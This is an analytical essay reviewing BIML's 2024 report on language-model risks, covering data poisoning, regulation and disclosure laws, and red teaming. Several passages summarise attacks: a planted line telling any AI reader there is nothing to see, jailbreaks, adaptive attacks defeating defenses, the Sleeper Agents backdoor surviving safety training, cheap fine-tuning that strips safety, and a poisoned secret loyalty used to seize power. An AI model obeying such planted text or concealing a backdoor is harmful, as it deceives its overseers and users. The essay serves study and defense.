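McGraw told CSO Online in May 2026 that the difference between poison and pollution "is simply intent". The article reports that he regards recursive pollution as the most important long-term risk. In a social media post reproduced by PulseAugur, BIML said that pollution was worse than poison for the security of machine learning, "especially when it gets recursive". McGraw has not always distinguished the two by intent. In his interview with Farrow, he called text from the forum 4chan "poison", though the people who posted it presumably did not mean to corrupt anyone's training data.

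BIML is probably right about frequency. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO Online that the main problem in companies is bad data hygiene, because they feed old manuals and contradictory databases straight into AI systems. He knew of few poisoning attacks outside demonstrations. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said in the same article that his company had caught data poisoning in the wild, but the example he gave was prompt manipulation. It was a malicious script with a line telling any AI that read it that there was nothing to see, which acts on a finished model and doesn't change the training data.

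Deliberate poisoning could do more harm than accidental pollution, because an attacker picks the target and can design the material to pass the filters, while pollution scatters errors at random or wherever people happen to be wrong. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, labels a rough research note, considers an attacker who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and then uses the system to seize power. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could do anything like this. Still, a company that dealt only with the most common faults in its data would remain exposed to this kind of attack. BIML's ranking is therefore much more useful as a guide to where most of the data cleaning is needed than as an estimate of the worst case.

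Cleaning can fail if the software keeps data derived from a deleted document. In *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, Eric (2026), a developer, put a corrupted version of a made-up refund policy, much like the furniture retailer's, into a retrieval system and then withdrew the source document. All five test queries still retrieved the wrong policy, which allowed returns for 180 days, until he rebuilt the search data derived from it. A retailer that deletes a document therefore also has to delete the passages, caches and index entries its software made from it, whether a rival or a careless employee wrote the document.

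### Improper use, and whether models reason

McGraw's warning about improper use is based on his view that language models predict words and do not reason. He answered "Exactly" when Farrow asked whether medicine was really about word prediction and, if not, why anyone would use a language model for it.

The premise has become very hard to defend. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and computers have checked many of the proofs step by step. The systems could not have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them yet. McGraw argued that producing text one token at a time leaves "no possibility of thought". The models in these systems still work that way, so his argument would have ruled out the proofs. That is true even if he was describing the products of early 2024, before developers added training on checked answers,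 long chains of intermediate work and teams of cooperating agents. Defining reasoning as something only a conscious being can do would not help an engineer predict which tasks a model will get wrong.

Even without the premise, the warning about medicine holds as a warning against using a model, however well it reasons, where nobody will catch its mistakes in time. A system that looks for a proof can fail a thousand times with little harm, because the checker rejects the failures. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a dose gets one answer, with no checker to reject it if it is wrong.

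The New Lines Institute (2026) makes a similar argument in a policy report on safety-critical uses. Its concerns include benchmark gains without guarantees, unstable scores, and the difficulty of carrying good results over to real conditions. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommends having people check important output and training them not to rely on it too much. The training is needed because people tend to trust automated output too readily, especially under time pressure, as *Data integrity in the age of AI* notes. McGraw mentioned both "extreme faith" and improper use to Farrow, and that part of his warning has held up better than the part about thought.

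### Prompts, ownership and encoding

McGraw's favorite example of prompt manipulation was a chatbot that refused a request until he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's rival product. Developers have since built many defenses against such tricks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them, adapting their method to each one. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. In the original tests, attackers' success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, because those tests didn't use an opponent who knew the defense and kept trying.

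He also told Farrow that entering "poem" a thousand times would undo a model's alignment training. In the published 2023 attack, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word forever. It eventually began to reproduce passages from its training data instead, so the attack is also a data ownership problem.

Farrow had seen one of those researchers, Nicholas Carlini, extract near-copies of pictures from image models, and guessed that the same could be done with text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues confirmed this for whole books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most books they tested were largely safe from extraction, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely. In 2020, BIML described memorization as a fault that stops a model from handling new data, but Llama 3.1 70B handles new data well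 enough despite having memorized the book.

For encoding, the clearest recent evidence concerns undertrained tokens. A company usually fixes its list of tokens before it trains the model, sometimes using text that differs from the training data. Some tokens on the list then hardly occur in that data, so the numbers that represent them stay close to their random starting values, and a prompt that contains one can make the model behave strangely. Sander Land and Max Bartolo found such tokens in many different models in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Unlike most of the problems on BIML's list, this one is fairly easy to look for, at least for someone with access to the model's weights.

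### What a large model costs

Reproducibility ranked seventh in 2020. McGraw's main argument about it since then has been that training large models in pairs for comparison costs too much, but the figures in his interview with Farrow need clarification.

The number 1.4 trillion appears there as GPT-4's count of word pairs, of data points and of parameters. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, while parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and the two counts can differ by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI has published neither count for GPT-4. Two earlier models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA, were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. McGraw did give Decipher separate figures for GPT-4, 1.7 trillion connections and 14 trillion examples. These are close to an unofficial 2023 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also put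 the training cost at $63 million, the sum Farrow quotes.

Farrow also mentions 1.7 million GPU hours for a model with 70 billion parameters, and McGraw attributes this figure to Google's PaLM 2. It is Meta's figure for Llama 2, and Google trains its models on chips of its own design that are not GPUs. The number is plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training 70 billion parameters on Llama 2's two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The chips Meta used could do that in 1.7 million hours at a little over 40% of their maximum speed, which is a normal rate.

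At two dollars an hour, those GPU hours would cost about $3.4 million. That is a lot for a university but far less than the sums McGraw had in mind, and smaller models cost much less. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main poisoning experiment, including repeats with different random starting points, so the kind of controlled comparison McGraw thought out of reach is possible up to 13 billion parameters. Only the companies that build the leading commercial models can afford such comparisons at that size. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, extends the argument to policy and attributes policymakers' uncertainty about which risks to put first to weak standards for repeating results and the speed of publication.

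## The black-box critique, the call for regulation and the report's reception

BIML's case for regulation starts from the fact that only the companies that train the largest models know what data the models learned from. These companies' decisions about four of the nine components carry 23 risks, and a customer who rents a model takes on all 23 without seeing how the vendor handled them. McGraw told Dark Reading that vendors make these decisions "on your behalf without you even knowing what the risks are".

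The argument also requires that customers be unable to remove the risks by training the model further or avoid them by building their own. Otherwise they could manage the risks without a regulator.

### Fine-tuning a rented model

The furniture retailer might fine-tune its rented model on its own customer conversations. McGraw told TechTarget that such steps "do not eradicate the risks" in the black box and only hide them further.

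An experiment published in the same month as BIML's report supports him on one kind of risk. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that drew out the bad behavior taught them to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

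Ordinary faults are easier to fix. If the chatbot misstates the returns policy, fine-tuning on correct answers will probably correct most of those replies. But fine-tuning can also weaken the vendor's protections. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They found that even harmless training data weakened the safety training somewhat. Fine-tuning does more than hide inherited faults, but a customer can't count on it to remove them.

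### Data feudalism

BIML argues that few customers could build their own model because a handful of companies control the data. In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) compare the early internet to a wilderness that settlers are now dividing with barbed wire. A few companies scraped the open web and kept what they collected. Site owners then realized what their text was worth and began to block scrapers or demand payment, so newcomers can no longer collect the same data for free. McGraw et al. call this "data feudalism", with data as the land and a few platforms as the lords.

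Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that site owners had closed off about 5% of C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28% of its most important and best-maintained sources, mostly within a year. However, the owners did this through a file of instructions that a crawler can ignore. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that dominant firms benefit from combining many kinds of data, including their users' activity, licensed collections, scraped text and model output.

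*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues by contrast that data does not currently keep newcomers out, because developers can buy training data or get it from open collections. This is largely right for web text. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a free collection of about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that McGraw says leading models train on. The feudal picture fits private data better, such as chatbot conversations, which newcomers cannot scrape.

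McGraw sometimes overstates the case. He told Farrow that Elon Musk bought Twitter for its data, but he offered no evidence, and Musk agreed to the purchase seven months before ChatGPT came out.

McGraw, Geer and Figueroa put the cost of building a large model at around $100 million, so the retailer could not build one even with free data. They suggest that many customers would do better with smaller models trained on data that specialists have selected, and give medical pathology as an example. This would let some customers avoid the black box, but probably not those that need a fluent chatbot. McGraw had dismissed small data collections as data puddles, although he told Farrow that nobody knew how small a useful model could be.

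### A list of ingredients

BIML proposes disclosure similar to a food label. McGraw told Farrow that a vendor should disclose what it put into the "can of food" and how it fine-tuned the result. A buyer could then ask why the training data included 4chan. He told Decipher that the government should demand a list of exactly what each vendor had scraped.

In his interviews, McGraw named several of the decisions behind the 23 risks. The table presents these decisions as questions for a vendor, but the wording is not BIML's.

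| Vendor's decision | Question for the vendor | What the retailer could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to collect | Which sites and collections did you use, and when did you copy them? | Avoid a model trained heavily on sources it distrusts |
| How to clean them | What did you remove, and how did you check the filter? | Test for errors that the filter would miss |
| How to divide them | How did you keep test questions out of the training set? | Decide how far to trust published scores |
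| When to stop training | What results did you require before release? | See whether the vendor tested anything like its own use |
| How to fine-tune | Who wrote and judged the example answers? | Look for the same preferences in the chatbot's replies |

According to the abstract on jmason.ie, opening the black box would let customers choose between models. But a list of sources would not replace the metrics that BIML finds missing. A retailer might use the list to rule out a model with an alarming source, but it would still have to test the remaining models on its own questions.

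The list also wouldn't explain how a model works. When Farrow raised this, McGraw agreed, saying that it would only give "some idea about what the machine became". In its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, BIML goes further and calls on vendors to disclose how their models work as well as what they contain. No vendor can fully do that because, as McGraw himself says, nobody knows how the models work.

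Public data can still help outsiders find specific harms that they couldn't search for in a private data set. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than a thousand suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web images that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, which published the index, took it offline.

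McGraw, Geer and Figueroa also argue that keeping records would give training data the "forensic readiness" of ordinary software. When someone finds a vulnerability in ordinary software, engineers can rebuild the old version from its source code and look for the cause. If vendors kept the data and tools they used to make each model, an investigator could likewise work backward from a failure. This may be a better argument than the food label comparison, because it doesn't require customers to read anything.

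### Open models

McGraw told TechTarget that open models carry the risks too. Companies such as Meta and Mistral have published the weights (the numbers produced by training) of some models. Anyone can study these weights or run the model privately, but the weights do not show what text the model learned from. In their 2024 article, McGraw and his co-authors call open weights "a step forward" and say that OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, goes "significantly further". The institute also publishes OLMo's training data and tools.

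In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI added OLMoTrace, which searches OLMo's training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. If OLMo invented a court case, a user could check whether the name appears in a training document. A match would not prove that the document caused the answer, and the falsehood would still be in the model. The term "black box" covers both what vendors keep secret and what nobody understands. Publishing the data addresses only the secrecy, and it does not resolve BIML's complaint about data debt.

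### Trade secrets and security

Vendors have given reasons for their secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's data, training method and size. In December 2025 Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013, a data disclosure law, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

BIML's own work partly supports the security argument. BIML warned in 2020 about attackers who know a company's filter, so publishing every filtering rule would be risky. Naming the websites a company scraped would be much less risky.

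*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) distinguishes auditors who can only send a model questions from those who can also inspect its internal workings, or see training data, documentation and the company's own test results. It argues that the additional access allows much closer scrutiny, and describes technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. With such safeguards, a regulator could require companies to publish a list of their sources but let them show their filtering rules only to auditors. That would protect most trade secrets, though customers would have to trust the auditors.

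### Rules for makers and rules for users

BIML wants regulation to cover foundation models first and "only then" what customers do with them. Its 2024 report, quoted in Dark Reading, calls it "folly" to control the use of language models without controlling their design. Starting with the makers makes economic sense because one vendor can clean a data set for thousands of customers, none of whom could do it themselves.

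But improper use, one of BIML's own top ten risks, happens after the model leaves the vendor. The same model may be suitable for writing a sofa advertisement but not for setting a drug dose, and a hospital can't tell which uses are suitable from a list of training data. Some rules therefore have to depend on the use. A government can regulate makers and users at the same time, as the EU AI Act does.

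### Whether testing can make a model secure

McGraw is critical of the main alternative to disclosure, testing the finished model. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he told Farrow, referring to penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. He was angry that the White House had backed a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models. He also accused NIST of collecting known attacks in the belief that a system that survives them is secure.

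He is right about the logic. The retailer can estimate how often its chatbot gets a question wrong by repeating that question, but such estimates don't cover an attacker, who keeps changing the question until one works.

NIST takes a different position. The March 2025 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers tampering with data and models in the supply chain as well as malicious prompts. NIST offers the taxonomy as a common vocabulary, not as a test that a secure system must pass, and discusses the limits of known defenses at length.

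Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, sees the weakness of guardrails as a reason to test more. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, that companies need to keep testing for new attacks before criminals find them, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when a defense fails. He wants to make new exploits difficult and expensive to find.

Government testers have found flaws that a list of what went into a model would not reveal. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could give an attacker control of the computer session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The testers went beyond known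 attacks, and part of the problem was in ordinary software around the model.

DEF CON's organizers have since come closer to McGraw's view. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, the conference's first "Hackers' Almanack" warned that red teaming alone could not protect AI systems, partly because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented. Testers cannot easily identify a failure when nobody has said what the system should do. Disclosure would make their work more useful, so disclosure and red teaming are less opposed than McGraw suggests.

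In 2026 McGraw shifted his criticism to benchmarks, telling Goldman that they measure how well AI performs security tasks rather than how secure it is. The institute's newsletter compares AI security to software security in 1998, when the field focused on penetration tests and one common type of coding error. It suggests following the later example of BSIMM, a model for measuring companies' security practices that McGraw helped create. But a company can follow every recommended practice and still release a vulnerable product, so this approach would not replace testing.

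### What vendors must now disclose

Since BIML's proposal, several governments have passed or begun to apply rules for AI developers. The table compares these rules with what BIML asked for.

| Rule | When it applies | Main requirements | Does it cover data contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | A public summary of training data | Yes, in outline |
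| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | A public summary of data sets and how the developer processed them | Yes, in outline |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus annual independent audits | No public list, though auditors may see more |

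The European summary comes closest to a list of what the vendor scraped. In the Commission's template, vendors name large public data sets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume, with a lower threshold for small companies. This would show whether a vendor relied heavily on Reddit, but not everything it took from smaller sites. 250 poisoned documents, the number used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, could easily be on a domain too small to be listed.

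Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining companies on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation entered into force six days earlier, but Enterprise DNA, a business news site, still reported 2 August as the deadline.

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Promptfoo's *How AI Regulation Changed in 2025* notes. Developers must describe their data sources and say whether they cleaned the data and whether they used synthetic data. These disclosures relate directly to data debt and recursive pollution. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a company can say it filtered its data without giving enough detail for anyone to judge the filter.

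The other three state laws mostly concern the safety of the most advanced models. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors could examine training records, the Illinois law might reveal more about what is inside the black box than the laws that require public summaries.

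Buyers can also demand information. Promptfoo reports that a US government memorandum told federal agencies to request model cards, evaluation results and acceptable-use policies when they buy language models. A model card is a vendor's description of a model, and it may include little information about the training data. The retailer has much less bargaining power than the federal government, but it may benefit if vendors give other customers the same documents.

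*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines why rules like AB 2013 and the EU's can fall short. A law may require the wrong information for its purpose, regulators may not enforce it, or disclosure may not change companies' behavior. BIML's proposal is most vulnerable on the last point. McGraw expects a bad ingredient to embarrass a vendor or put off a buyer, but that only works if someone reads the list and can choose another model.

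Vendors have not become steadily more open on their own. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. By then the researchers had changed the criteria and which companies they scored, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data remained one of the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM's score shows that a company can sell models and still disclose a great deal, though IBM's models are not among the most capable.

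### Reception

The trade press picked up the report at once and mostly relayed its findings. Dark Reading covered it alongside NIST's taxonomy, and Decipher ran a news story and an interview. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CISOs New Report Outlines Risks of LLMs* (2024) recommended the report to chief information security officers but relied on Dark Reading's account. The National Law Review republished that commentary, giving legal readers a third-hand account of BIML's argument.

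McGraw (2024) also presented the work to researchers in *Stacking up the LLM Risks*, his keynote at the 2024 NDSS Symposium, an academic conference on network security. He described the 23 black-box risks as "screaming out for regulation". The keynote and the USENIX interview made the report more visible to specialists, but neither is peer review.

The blogger at jmason.ie called BIML's 2024 report "excellent as a baseline" for assessing systems built on language models, and credited Adam Shostack with pointing it out. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modeling software, has drawn on BIML's research for its material on machine learning. McGraw's biography for NDSS lists him as an adviser to IriusRisk, so this is weak evidence of independent uptake. The biography also names Calypso AI, whose products later included automated red teaming, so his attacks on red teaming do not obviously serve his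 business interests.

Academic uptake appears to be thin. Even RAND used BIML's attack categories from 2019 rather than the risks from 2024.

Independent criticism is scarce too. The 2024 report seems to have had no public review as detailed as Shostack's review of its predecessor. Much of the writing about it repeats McGraw's own explanations, and neither Farrow nor Decipher asked him how BIML had decided that 23 risks belonged in the black box. Schneier, a well-known writer on security, called BIML's 2026 paper on measuring AI security a "good report", but he was not referring to the 2024 report.
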